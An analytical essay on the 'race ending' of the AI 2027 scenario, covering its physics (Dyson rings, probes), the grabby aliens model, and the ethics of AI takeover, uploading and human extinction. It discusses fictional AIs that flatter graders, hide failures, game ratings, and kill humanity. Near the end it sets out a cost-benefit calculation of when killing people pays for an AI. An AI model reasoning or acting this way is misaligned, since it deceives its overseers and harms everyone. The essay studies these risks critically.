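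But these amounts are tiny by the standards of the solar system. A trillion tonnes is about 3 billionths of Mercury's mass, and the satellites would catch about one part in 280 million of the sun's light. The rings of 2035 are at most the beginning of a Dyson swarm, a very large number of satellites orbiting the sun that would catch most of its light once complete.

The AIs also have to launch the material. Each kilogram takes at least v²/2 joules, where v is the escape velocity, the speed an object needs to leave a planet or moon for good. The table gives this minimum for a trillion tonnes, spread over five years.

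| Source of the material | Energy per kilogram | Total energy | Average power over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 63 million joules | 6.3 × 10^22 J | 400 terawatts |
| Mercury | 9 million joules | 9.0 × 10^21 J | 57 terawatts |
| The moon | 2.8 million joules | 2.8 × 10^21 J | 18 terawatts |

Lifting the material from Mercury would therefore take about three times humanity's present energy use, even with perfect machines. If only a tenth of the energy went into lifting and the rest into processing and waste, the project would need 570 terawatts. Once the satellites were working, they would need only two to three days to generate as much energy as the project had used, if they turned a third of the sunlight that hit them into useful power.

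An economy of today's size could not spare that much power, so the schedule depends on how fast the robot economy grows. The human economy doubles about every twenty years. In the story, growth speeds up roughly thirtyfold, so the economy would double every seven or eight months. If the robots used 20 terawatts in 2030 and kept up that pace, they would be using nearly 5,000 terawatts by 2035. If their economy doubled only every two years, they would be using about 110, too little for the Mercury project.

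As evidence that growth could be fast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that Tesla's Shanghai factory weighs well under a million tons and produces 1.5 million tons of cars a year. The AI Futures Project adds that some plants and insects double in weeks. The comparison with cars is loose because a car factory buys its steel and parts from mines, mills and other factories, which also have weight. An economy that had to reproduce all of them would take longer to double than its fastest factory takes to produce its own weight in goods.

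### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked out how a civilization could build a full Dyson swarm. They wanted to know how easily aliens could have reached us. They assumed that within a few millennia people will be able to imitate anything found in nature and automate any task.

Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that throw material into space, where factories turn half of it into solar collectors. The collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining and so produces more collectors. Material takes five years to get from the ground to its final orbit. Even so, the whole planet is gone after 31 years, most of it in the last four.

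In the race ending, the AIs finish their rings about as long after leaving Earth as Armstrong and Sandberg allow for processing a single batch of material. Armstrong and Sandberg's first square kilometre of panels would lift at most about 5 million tonnes in five years. To lift a trillion tonnes in that time, the AIs would need about 190,000 square kilometres of panels from the first day, an area nearly as large as Great Britain. They would also have to turn the material into satellites much faster.

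Armstrong and Sandberg chose cautious assumptions. AIs with an industrial economy could start with more than one square kilometre, and they could begin with the moon, which is closer and easier to launch from. So 2035 isn't impossible, but that date requires the fast growth described above. Building the rings only requires machines that can build more machines, so with slower growth the AIs might still finish them a few decades later.

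### Probes to other galaxies

The rings would be a step towards reaching the rest of the universe. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, a probe carries a 30-gram machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself. Nearly all the rest of the probe is for slowing down on arrival. With fusion rockets for braking, it weighs 15 tonnes and travels at 80% of the speed of light. A launcher that stays behind, such as a very long electromagnetic gun, provides the initial speed.

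In "Eternity in Six Hours", Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at 80% of light speed could reach about 760 million galaxies. They assume two are sent to each, in case one hits a speck of dust. Launching them all takes 1.4 × 10^30 joules. A full Dyson swarm could supply this in six hours if it converted a third of the sun's light into usable power and the launcher were 50% efficient. Flying straight to distant galaxies takes little more energy than flying to near ones, so the probes don't need to hop from star to star.

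The launches would take six hours with 30-gram machines, which nobody knows how to build. With 500-ton machines based on a cautious design from 1980, they would take 11,400 years.

The rings of 2035 would be far too small to launch the whole fleet quickly. With the same efficiencies, a trillion tonnes of collectors could launch one 15-tonne probe about every 66 minutes. At that rate, launching the full fleet would take about 190,000 years. The AIs could start launching immediately, but they would do much better to finish the Dyson swarm first.

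### Why expect no aliens nearby?

The race ending closes by listing distances of four light years to Alpha Centauri and 25,000 to the edge of the galaxy. It adds that the nearest aliens are probably at least fifty million light years beyond that, for "compelling theoretical reasons". The AI Futures Project cites no source for this, even in the PDF edition, which prints the web links for each page. The most likely source is the "grabby aliens" model, although the distances it implies are even greater.

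The model addresses the old puzzle of why we see no alien civilizations. Aaronson points out in *Once we can see them, it's too late* that even if most of them destroyed themselves or hid, we would notice a single one that spread across a billion light years and remade everything.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) adds a second puzzle, that we seem to have arrived too early. Life probably has to pass several "hard steps" to reach our level, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are *n* such steps, the chance of completing them all within time *T* is proportional to *T* to the power *n*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most stars will outlast the sun, some by a factor of about two thousand, so nearly all advanced life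 should appear long after today.

Hanson and his co-authors explain this with a deadline. Grabby civilizations expand fast, visibly change the space they control, and prevent newcomers like us from arising there. They will eventually fill the universe, so a civilization that looks out on an empty sky must have arisen before they arrived. The model needs only three numbers:

- The history of life on Earth gives a rough count of the hard steps.
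- Our own date, which the model treats as typical, indicates how often grabby civilizations arise.
- The empty sky suggests how fast they expand. Slow ones would take up large patches of our sky, but we would have little time to see fast ones before they arrived, so they probably spread at more than half the speed of light.

On these estimates, we or our descendants would meet aliens in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Hanson and colleagues also give two detailed cases. In the first, civilizations expand at half the speed of light, and a quarter of them meet another within 488 million years. In the second, they expand at three-quarters of light speed, and a quarter meet another within 188 million years. Ignoring the expansion of space, a civilization would spread fifty million light years in about 100 million years in the first case and 67 million in the second. In both cases, the chance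 of meeting another civilization within that distance is below one in four, so the story's figure works as a cautious minimum.

The definition of grabby civilizations assumes that they are easy to see, and one could reject that assumption. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand in ways that are hard to detect, so the lack of a visible frontier is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues allow for regions that look only slightly different from the rest of space. In that case, they can no longer use the empty sky to estimate how fast civilizations expand, but the deadline argument still works as long as we would have noticed being inside such a region.

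AI takeovers elsewhere wouldn't explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations either, because a misaligned AI that killed its makers and then behaved like Consensus-1 would itself be a grabby civilization.

### Would the AIs' civilization be worth anything?

The scenario ends by saying that Earth-born civilization has "a glorious future", but one without us. There is a serious argument for taking this phrase literally, though it could be ironic. If an asteroid killed everyone, civilization would end, and all the good lives that later generations might have led would be lost. After the race ending, civilization survives and can reach hundreds of millions of galaxies. If what matters is how well the lives of conscious beings go, then AIs count as much as humans do. On this view, caring more about a future because humans are in it is an arbitrary preference, like favouring people from one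 continent. Everyone now alive would eventually die and be replaced by others anyway.

This argument holds only if the AIs are conscious, and they may not be. In a note on whether the AIs are sentient or truly understand anything, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that the question doesn't matter for their story, and they invite sceptics to read "understands" as "behaves as if it understands". This is reasonable for the plot, since an AI that only behaved as if it wanted power would be just as dangerous. But it leaves open whether the ending has any value. If Agent-4 isn't conscious, the colliders and satellites benefit nobody, and the human-like creatures may be the only beings on Earth with any experiences.

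If the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness, whatever it runs on, there is some reason to expect that AIs this capable would be conscious. Their own testimony wouldn't settle the matter, because an AI that learned from human writing could claim to be sentient whether or not it was. Some AIs in the story already make this claim in 2027.

Conscious AIs might still spend their time on things of little worth. Agent-4 wants to write working code, gain knowledge and strengthen the collective. Many people value knowledge too, but none of these goals requires friendship, play or love. It is also unclear from the story whether the copies enjoy their work. If they suffered, a civilization spanning galaxies would be worse than an empty universe.

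A defender of the AIs can reply that we know very little about their lives, which might be better than ours as easily as worse. The defender can also ask whose values should set the standard, since humans disagree about what makes a life good. But we know that human lives can be worth living, and we don't know whether an AI civilization would be conscious or, if it were, whether it would be happy. If each had an even chance, the chance of both would be only 25%. The relevant comparison is also with a future in which people stay in control, rather than with an empty universe. Those people could settle the same galaxies, and could create happy AIs if they came to think this worthwhile, although they might also treat their AIs badly.

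Whatever the AIs' lives are like, Consensus-1 has wronged the people it killed. The comparison with one generation replacing another fails here, because children don't normally kill their parents to make room. About eight billion people die without having agreed to any of it, at a time when most diseases are curable and they might have expected very long lives. Someone who values the AI civilization can agree that the killing is a terrible crime and still hold that the future as a whole isn't lost.

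Even someone who thinks the AIs' future would be wonderful has little reason to think it requires killing people. A civilization of AIs that left the Earth to people could be almost exactly as large, because Mercury alone has more than 300 million times the mass of a trillion-tonne ring, and the Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the sun's light.

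## What is left of humanity in the AIs' world?

In the race ending, two traces of humanity remain on Earth in 2035: human-like creatures that the AIs engineered to watch and approve of their results, and a store of genomes and brain scans. The creatures are a fairly natural result of how OpenBrain trained Agent-4, although an AI that thought carefully about its own goals might have ended up with something quite different. The scans could bring back the people of 2030 only if somebody ran them, and philosophers disagree about whether that would count as survival.

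### From ratings to admirers

The creatures appear in a single sentence of the scenario. They sit all day in rooms that look like offices, view readouts of what is going on and get excited about all of it. The AI Futures Project gives one reason for their existence, which is that this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. Readers have to work out most of how those drives led to the creatures from other parts of the scenario and its notes.

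The AIs' dishonesty starts with ratings. Even Agent-1, an early model, tells researchers what they want to hear, and in a few staged tests it hides evidence that it failed a task. Real chatbots have done similar things. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example of invented citations. Raters preferred claims with sources, so chatbots learned to supply them, and made them up when no suitable source existed. Some research suggests that the chatbots sometimes know the citation is fake.

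An AI may at first impress people as a means to another goal. Training teaches Agent-3 to gather information, accumulate resources and flatter various humans, which it does at first to be a better assistant. But working out each time why flattery would help takes computation and occasionally gets in the way. Agent-3 scores better when it skips that step, so it skips it more and more, until it almost never thinks about the original reason. By then it has a drive to impress people as an end in itself.

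*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes a small experiment in which something like this happened. Researchers trained a tiny neural network to find a piece of cheese in virtual mazes, always placing it near the top right. When they later moved the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the top right corner. Going to the corner and going to the cheese had earned the same score in training, and the network happened to learn to go to the corner.

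A drive to impress people could outlast the people in the same way. The admirers need not be the AI's own developers, or understand what they are admiring. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that has trained on thousands of video games and come to like making scores go up. If somebody added a shiny score counter to its office chat program, it might neglect some of its work to raise the number, even though the number meant nothing. The creatures would play the same role as the counter, giving the AI admiration to seek even if that admiration meant nothing.

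Consensus-1 engineered creatures to approve of its work instead of keeping some people for the job, probably because people are unreliable admirers. They get bored and ask awkward questions, and any who were kept might resent what had happened to everyone else. The creatures approve every time. This explanation is a guess, because AI 2027 never describes them as cheaper or more reliable than people, but it is hard to see why else the AIs would go to the trouble of making them.

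### The missing human graders

The derivation has a gap, because by September 2027 AIs do nearly all the grading at OpenBrain, and copies of Agent-3 and of Agent-4 itself evaluate Agent-4's work. Kokotajlo and Lifland's note on the race ending accordingly describes Agent-4 as wanting to impress "various automated evaluation systems" and doesn't mention people. An AI with that drive would more naturally fill a building with grading software that always gave full marks.

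Agent-4 might have inherited an interest in human admirers from Agent-3, since it began as a copy of Agent-3, which had learned to flatter humans. The interest would then have to last through a much heavier round of training with hardly any human graders. It could, because training mostly removes habits that lower the AI's score, and this one might not have lowered it. Alternatively, Agent-4 might have learned a general liking for evaluators and treated humans as the standard example because it had read so much human writing. Neither explanation is far-fetched, but the story depends on one of them being true.

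Approval is also a small part of what Agent-4 wants. Most of its drives concern everyday programming work, knowledge and power. By power, Kokotajlo and Lifland mean the ability to achieve many different goals. In a programming task, gaining power may only mean securing more chips, but the same drive could generalize to power over governments. Nearly everything the AIs build by 2035 serves these other drives, and the offices would take up a negligible share of their resources.

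### Corgis and wolves

According to the AI Futures Project, the creatures are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". People turned wolves into dogs by keeping the traits they liked and breeding out many of the others. A corgi still has much of a wolf's sociability, but it is small, short-legged and friendly, and relies on people for food. Breeders wanted a dog that could drive cattle, and later a pet, and didn't consider whether the changes were good for wolves.

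If the comparison holds, the creatures keep the human traits that make their approval satisfying to Agent-4, perhaps an expressive face, enough intelligence to look at a chart, and the capacity for excitement. They have lost the traits that make people withhold approval, such as doubt, boredom and plans of their own. They may not understand the readouts, since they approve of everything anyway. Just as most corgis would do badly in the wild, the creatures probably couldn't feed themselves or run a society if the AIs disappeared.

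In the race ending, the creatures please the AIs by being easily pleased, whereas dogs please their owners partly by being eager to please. The AIs also had far less time than dog breeders did. They killed humanity in mid-2030, so any creature they made afterwards would be under five years old in 2035, and still a child unless it grew up unusually fast. Wolves still exist alongside corgis, but no ordinary humans are left alive in this ending.

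### How likely is this drive?

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who helped write the scenario, were far from sure that training would produce drives of this kind. Kokotajlo listed six possible sources of an AI's goals, and all three gave their own estimates of how likely each source was to feature prominently in an AI at Agent-3's level. The estimates add up to more than 100% because an AI could have goals from several sources at once.

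| Where the AI's goals come from | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The written Spec | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward itself | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward in training, including broadly useful ones like knowledge and power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Anything else, such as moral reasoning or science fiction in the training data | 50% | 90% | 50% |

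Agent-4's drives belong in the fifth row. Kokotajlo himself thought an unintended version of the Spec was more likely to play a part, at least in Agent-3.

What the AI wants affects what would be left of humanity. An AI that wanted reward itself could give itself the highest possible score and would not need people for that. One with a distorted version of the Spec might keep real people in some arrangement they would hate. In the LessWrong discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post about how many people would die, one commenter imagined an AI that kills everyone in the process of filling the Earth with rewarding work for a personal assistant. An AI that had come to care about people, even weakly, might leave them alone.

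Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that an AI's exact goals are so hard to predict that any single answer will probably be wrong. The team made itself choose one anyway, that the AIs come to value broadly useful things for their own sake, and he recalled giving it a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. For the creatures to exist, that answer would have to be right, and the AIs would also have to keep a taste for human-like approval and decide to satisfy it with living bodies, so the creatures must be a good deal less likely than the general type of goal they illustrate.

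### Substitutes for people

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a similar argument in chapters 4 and 5 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which also tells its own story of extinction. They compare training to evolution. Our ancestors did better if they ate energy-rich food, so people evolved a taste for sweetness. People now satisfy that taste with sucralose, which provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution had selected for would have found this very hard to predict.

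Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences would be strange and practically impossible to predict from its training. In one of their examples, a hypothetical AI that learns to delight its users might come to prefer artificial conversation partners. They also argue that even if an AI wanted something people can provide, people would be very unlikely to be the best source of it. The race ending illustrates this, because its creatures replace human approval roughly as sucralose replaces sugar.

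The two accounts differ in how specific they are. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that the AI will want something other than what we'd like, but they don't think anyone can work out what. The AI Futures Project picked one possibility anyway. If the book's argument is right, the creatures are one example from a huge range of possible outcomes, most of which would contain nothing human-like.

The analogy with evolution suggests, but doesn't establish, that substitutes replace the original. People who like sucralose usually still like sugar, and many of them still want children, which is fairly close to what evolution selected for. Developers, unlike evolution, can also test an AI and retrain it when they don't like what they find, although OpenBrain does this badly. An AI that likes approval might keep both the creatures and people, unless the people were in its way.

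### Would the drive survive reflection?

When Agent-4 decides which of its drives it endorses, a liking for praise from graders seems an obvious one to drop. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a related point in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He thinks it is possible but unlikely that AIs will want to do something to people because people were so prominent in their training, partly because an AI that reflected would probably endorse something less specific than caring in this way about the state of living humans.

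Agent-4 has already outgrown one part of its training, the Spec. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare its attitude to that of an adult who no longer believes in the religion they grew up in. Agent-4 also understands AI training better than any human, so it could see exactly how it acquired its taste for approval.

But knowing where a taste comes from doesn't usually get rid of it. People who understand why evolution gave them a sweet tooth still eat dessert. An AI can only judge one of its drives by its other drives, and those give it little reason to reject one that takes so few resources to satisfy. Agent-4 would have a better reason to drop the drive if it interfered with research, for instance by leading copies to produce results that only looked impressive. That problem might go away once some offices full of creatures satisfied the drive.

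It also isn't clear what "less specific" would mean here. Agent-4 might still want good evaluations but stop minding who gave them, in which case software could provide them. Or it might decide that it wants to deserve approval, and then it wouldn't need an audience. Greenblatt was discussing AIs with preferences about people who are already alive, so his argument doesn't directly rule out the creatures, which are new beings. But it does make them look like the product of a drive that nobody has examined closely, and by 2035 Agent-4 has had plenty of time to examine it.

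Kokotajlo gives a reason to doubt that anyone can predict where reflection leads. Two friends with similar values can take an introductory philosophy class and end up disagreeing strongly about its thought experiments. One of them might have reached a different view after watching a different film the night before, or if a crush had made a different face on first hearing the problem. Small chance events might also affect how AIs extend their goals to situations unlike any in their training. The Agent-4 collective also lives through about a decade of its own history in two months, as ideas spread and mutate among the copies. This unpredictability makes any particular result less likely, including the creatures, but it is no reason to expect a kinder one.

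A commenter on Greenblatt's post expects something cruder than the race ending. The commenter thinks that if AIs take over, the attempt to make them care about people has probably failed almost completely. In the rare cases where some human-related goal did survive, the commenter expects that 99% of the time (an admittedly made-up number) the result would be low-fidelity simulated humans saying "amazing work!!!" around the clock. Unlike Greenblatt, the commenter thinks such a goal would keep its silly and specific form.

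### Why make them of flesh?

Simulated admirers seem more natural than living ones, because Agent-4 received every evaluation during training as data, and a simulation could send it exactly the same data without bodies or offices. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that an AI that wanted humans around might settle for a fake, just as someone who wants a pet can be satisfied with a plush toy.

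A substitute satisfies some wishes and not others. Many people who want a dog would not accept a toy, because they want a real dog and can tell the difference. Whether Agent-4 would accept a simulation depends on what exactly its drive is for. In the scenario, even a newly trained model understands human concepts about as well as people do, so the drive could be tied to the concept of an impressed human being. In that case, a chatbot that typed compliments might not satisfy it. If the drive is instead tied to the incoming praise, anything that produced praise would do.

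Energy doesn't settle the question as clearly as one might expect. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a human brain does about 10^15 operations per second. At the efficiency they assume, that takes two and a half of the leading AI chips of 2024, and by their figures for a large datacenter each chip needs about 800 watts:

2.5 × 800 W = 2,000 W

A full brain simulation on old chips would need about 6,000 watts of sunlight if solar panels turned a third of the light into electricity. A living body runs on about 100 watts of food, which takes 10,000 watts of sunlight to grow if crops store 1% of the light that falls on them. The two would therefore use roughly the same amount of sunlight. By 2035 the AIs would have far better chips, and a simulation that only had to look pleased could leave out most of the brain. Based on energy use alone, they would probably choose software, but the difference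 would hardly matter to a civilization with rings of satellites around the sun.

### Could the creatures be happy?

The AI Futures Project doesn't address whether the creatures feel anything. If they have living brains modelled on ours, they are probably conscious. The case for this is much stronger than it is for the AIs and, like the case for dogs, rests on similarities to our brains and behaviour. There would be much less reason to think crude simulations were conscious. An AI that chose to simulate the creatures might therefore create no one who could enjoy the world of 2035 or suffer in it.

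If the creatures were conscious, they would have interests of their own, at least in food, company and freedom from pain. They seem to be excited all day, and excitement normally feels good. The simplest way to produce this behaviour in a human-like brain may be to make it enjoy the work. But the AIs' drive only requires the creatures to show approval, so the AIs would have no reason to care if some of them were miserable. Dog breeders made a comparable mistake when they bred some dogs for flat faces that people find appealing, and many of these dogs struggle to breathe.

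Even if the creatures are content, many people would find something wrong with making beings that can't doubt or wonder about anything. If someone did this to an existing child, the child would lose a great deal. The creatures have lost nothing in that sense, because they would otherwise never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. If the creatures' lives are good overall, it is hard to say that the AIs have wronged them. Still, the AIs could have filled the same offices with beings who had richer lives, or left the original humans alone.

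### What the memory bank holds

The memory bank contains the genomes of all animals and plants, not only humans, along with brain scans where appropriate. The AI Futures Project calls these the only surviving artifacts of the earlier era, so wild animals and plants have presumably died out too. Taken literally, that description excludes human knowledge, but the AIs must still have much of it because they learned from human writing.

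The AIs could use the stored genomes to revive the human species, but everyone born that way would be a new person, just as identical twins are two people with separate memories despite having practically the same genome. Only the brain scans are relevant to whether the victims of 2030 are dead.

Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest in a note that arguably only a few people died. They would be right only if the scans contain enough of each brain, somebody runs them, and a running scan is conscious and is the original person, or close enough. Whether the scans contain enough is partly an engineering problem. The AIs know how to upload minds, which is possible in the story by 2029. But the victims are dead or dying when the robots arrive, and brain tissue starts to break down within minutes once blood stops flowing. With about eight billion bodies to reach, some of the scans would probably be poor.

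### Is a copy the same person?

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known thought experiment on whether being replicated is as good as surviving. A machine on Earth scans your body, destroys it, and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica. The replica remembers your life, loves your family and carries on with your plans. Parfit argued that this psychological continuity is what matters in survival, even if it doesn't come about through the same brain. He thought using the machine would be about as good as ordinary survival.

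Parfit then changed the example so that the machine leaves the original alive. There are two people, one on each planet, and they can't both be you. He concluded that identity is not what matters. Even if the replica is strictly somebody else, it gives you most of what you had reason to want from staying alive. On this view, the note about only a few deaths could be right, as long as the AIs ran the scans faithfully.

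Other philosophers think a person is a living human animal. If they are right, everyone the bioweapons killed stays dead, and the most the AIs could do is create new people who mistakenly believe they lived through 2030.

In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers separates the question of whether an upload would be conscious from whether it would be you. He thinks it could be conscious. If someone's neurons were replaced one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, the person would behave normally throughout, and it seems implausible that their experience would fade or suddenly vanish without their noticing.

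Chalmers finds a serious argument on each side of whether an upload would be the same person. If a machine copies your brain and leaves you unharmed, the copy seems to be someone else, and it is hard to see how killing you afterwards could turn the copy into you. But if doctors replaced 1% of your brain each month, you would seem to survive each step, and therefore the whole process, and doing the same thing faster shouldn't change whether you survive. Chalmers regards gradual uploading as the safest kind, because the person stays conscious and there is never a second candidate for being that person. The victims in the race ending get nearly the opposite, since they die first and a copy starts up years later, if ever.

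### A scan that nobody runs

By 2035 the scans are still in storage, whereas Parfit's replica wakes up on Mars. They contain records of memories, but nobody is remembering anything. The victims' situation differs from that of patients under deep anaesthesia, who also have no thoughts for a while but are certainly still alive. A patient's brain can start thinking again by itself, and doctors intend to wake the patient. A scan can do nothing unless the AIs run it, and they have not committed to doing so.

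Even someone who fully accepts Parfit's view should therefore multiply the chance that a revived copy counts as the same person by the chance that the AIs ever revive the victim. If those chances are, for illustration, 50% and 10%, the victim has a 5% chance of having survived. The result depends heavily on the AIs' plans.

The AIs would have enough energy to run the uploads. Running eight billion people at normal speed on 2024 chips, at 2,000 watts each, would take 16 terawatts. On the same assumptions as before, a trillion tonnes of satellites would supply about 28,000 times that. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one participant pointed out that a paused upload that never restarts is effectively dead. Another, apparently Greenblatt, agreed, but thought running some uploads would take so few resources that an AI with any motive to do it would go ahead. If the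 scans are still idle in 2035, the AIs may have no such motive, or they may be waiting for a use that hasn't come up yet.

The robots also took the scans "for future study or revival", and being studied could be worse than being stored. An AI curious about human minds might run a copy thousands of times under different conditions without telling it what was going on. Parfit's view is little comfort here, because the more closely a copy continues your life, the more reason you have to care what happens to it.

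### When uploading counts as death

In his estimate of how many people would die in an AI takeover, Greenblatt's definition of death includes changing people without their informed consent in ways that they would consider about as bad as dying, or that make them extremely different. One example he gives of such a death, which he considers unlikely, is an AI rewiring everyone's brain to be highly approving of it. That would be another way to make the creatures, starting from living people.

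Similarly, he counts uploading as death unless the person agrees to it or would be fine with it on reflection. This includes cases where someone could accept becoming an upload but strongly dislikes what happens to them afterwards. An advantage of this definition is that it doesn't require settling the argument between Parfit and his opponents first. If two people go through the same procedure, and one would welcome it as a longer life while the other would see it as the end, he counts one death.

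Participants in the LessWrong discussion questioned how much such consent is worth. An AI could make people choose between dying, living in poor conditions, and becoming an upload with a thousand times the standard of living. Most would choose the upload, but one participant called this ambiguous consent at best, and thought that most people, given their present beliefs, would see uploading as closer to death than to survival. Another suggested that many religious people would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens to be kept in a zoo. The participant who was apparently Greenblatt admitted that such cases are messy but didn't think they changed his estimates much. An AI that cared about people's wishes would probably avoid uploading them against their will, since keeping them physically alive takes few extra resources.

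Reflection after the upload raises a further difficulty, because the AI then controls everything the copy sees and can edit the copy itself, so it could keep making changes until the copy agreed. Consent would have to come from the person as they were before the upload, thinking it over with honest information and without interference, and the people of 2030 never get that chance.

By this definition, almost everyone alive at the start of 2030 is dead in 2035. The AIs could still change that if they ran the scans and gave the people lives those people would accept. Whether someone died in 2030 would then depend on what happens decades later. The creatures don't affect the count because Greenblatt excludes human-like beings that AIs might create later and that aren't really a continuation of people now living. The creatures may share most of our genes, but none of them continues the life of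 anyone who was killed.

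## Why did the authors write extinction rather than preservation?

The race ending's writers wrote what seemed most plausible to them at each step, and they gave their AI almost no concern for people. They don't appear to have published a full explanation of why Consensus-1 kills everyone instead of building around them. Their notes also cast doubt on the AI's lack of concern, which the ending depends on heavily.

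### What the authors have said

The AI Futures Project says it wasn't aiming for any particular ending. In a video about the scenario by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, one of the authors describes the future as branching into possible outcomes, and says the group could write only one path, or "one and a half" counting the second ending. This explains why they chose a single outcome, but not why killing people seemed more plausible than sparing them.

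Kokotajlo came closer to the subject in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, with the New York Times columnist Douthat (2025). Douthat suggested that people would become superfluous once the AIs were expanding into space, and asked what would happen then. Kokotajlo replied that the AIs would kill all the humans. Douthat compared this to exterminating a colony of bunnies that made it a little harder to grow carrots in the backyard, and Kokotajlo said yes. Douthat supplied both the motive and the comparison. Kokotajlo evidently thinks they fit his story, but he didn't say they were why the group wrote it that way.

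Later in the interview, Douthat guessed that a conscious AI would be more likely to wipe out humanity than one that pursued research for its own sake, because a conscious AI might form its own view of its cosmic destiny. Agent-4 is much closer to the second kind, so Kokotajlo had a good opportunity to explain its motive. He talked about consciousness instead, saying that AIs trained to be very good at hard tasks would have to learn to reflect on how they might be wrong.

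Since then, the authors' public statements have mostly concerned dates and policy. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, one of their revised forecasts moved superintelligence to 2034 and gave no date for the destruction of humanity. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo and Larsen argue for spreading the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade. The group's later *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe as a proposal rather than a prediction, sets out how to do this.

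Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that part of the motivation for the scenario was to wake up the world, which might suggest that the authors chose extinction for its shock value. But he was talking about what AI companies are trying to build and the arms race with China, not about how the story ends. He also finds the ending in which people survive alarming, and called it a "terrifying path", according to Rodriguez, who interviewed him for the podcast. Still, a wish to alarm people could have made extinction seem more plausible to the authors than it was, without their noticing.

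### The insect comparison

The AI Futures Project compares Agent-4's view of people to most people's view of insects to show that Agent-4 is indifferent to people rather than hateful. Someone building a house has nothing against the ants on the site but doesn't move the house to save them.

Taken literally, the comparison implies something milder than extinction. People kill enormous numbers of insects when they clear land or spray crops, but rarely go after the ones that aren't in their way. The bunny comparison has the same limit, since a gardener only needs the bunnies out of the garden. The narrator of the 80,000 Hours video adds a third comparison, saying humanity dies out for the same reason people killed off chimpanzees to build Kinshasa, but chimpanzees still live elsewhere in Africa. These comparisons explain why people would die wherever Consensus-1 wanted to build, but not why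 its drones would hunt down sailors on submarines.

People who care about insects have persuaded governments to protect certain butterflies and beetles. A minority of Agent-4's copies is unlikely to speak up for humans in the same way, because Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the collective as much more homogeneous than any human organization, with far less division into factions. If one copy doesn't care about people, probably none of them do. This uniformity would help people if Kokotajlo and Lifland were slightly wrong about Agent-4, because nearly all the copies would then care a little.

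Kokotajlo and Lifland partly qualify this comparison in note 83 of the main text, which allows for some concern about humans. They cite an older post by Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for related discussion. They don't claim there that Agent-4 would care enough to spare anyone, but even slight concern could change the ending, since sparing people might take very little of an AI's resources.

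### How Agent-4 came to care so little

In the scenario, the first attempt to give the AI good values works. Agent-3 learns to act like a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot, and this becomes its identity. Further training on difficult tasks then distorts that identity. The AI might come to think that a convenient turn of phrase isn't really dishonest, or that it may lie when a task requires it. By the time Agent-4 is finished, the original identity is unrecognizable.

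This is a convincing account of how an AI might lose its honesty, since a lie that the graders can't detect may earn a higher score. It is less convincing as an account of how an AI might lose its concern for human lives. Killing people presumably never earned Agent-4 a higher score, and a mild preference for people to stay alive would rarely have lowered its score. Agent-4 also learned from vast amounts of human writing, much of which takes for granted that killing everyone would be terrible. The story doesn't specify when or why that writing stopped influencing Agent-4.

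Agent-3 may never have cared about people. OpenBrain uses "harmless" to mean things like refusing to help with scams and bomb-making, and an AI could learn to refuse without caring about the victims. Or Agent-3 may have cared at first and stopped because nothing in the later training reinforced that concern. But the taste for approval that leads to the human-like creatures survives the same training, and a weak concern for people could have survived it too.

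### If delay is cheap, why kill anyone?

Consensus-1 kills people because they obstruct its expansion, even though it loses almost nothing by waiting and could mine other planets instead of the Earth. It is odd for an AI that can accept a delay of years to kill billions of people to avoid a delay that is probably much shorter.

If human lives count for nothing to an AI, any gain is enough reason to kill people. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt writes that keeping people physically alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks this would reduce the resources the AIs eventually have by well under a billionth. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post about the same question, guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth. For a company worth a trillion dollars,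 a billionth is $1,000. An AI willing to give up even that share of its future resources for humanity would have no reason to kill people just to build faster.

The AI also has to consider risk. Measure each of the following as a share of everything the AI could ever reach:

- *c* is what it loses by building around people.
- *r* is what it expects to lose to human interference if it leaves them alive.
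- *k* is what it expects to lose because its attack might go wrong.
- *w* is the most it would give up to keep people alive.

Killing people makes sense for the AI only if *c* + *r* is greater than *w* + *k*.

Suppose people are purely an obstacle, so *r* is zero, and *c* is a billionth. If the AI doesn't care about people at all, *w* is zero too. Even then, an attack is worthwhile only if it is extremely safe. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 1% of its future would make *k* ten times as large as *c*, and the AI would do better to build around people. Kokotajlo expects a real conflict to be messier than the one in the story, which would make *k* larger still.

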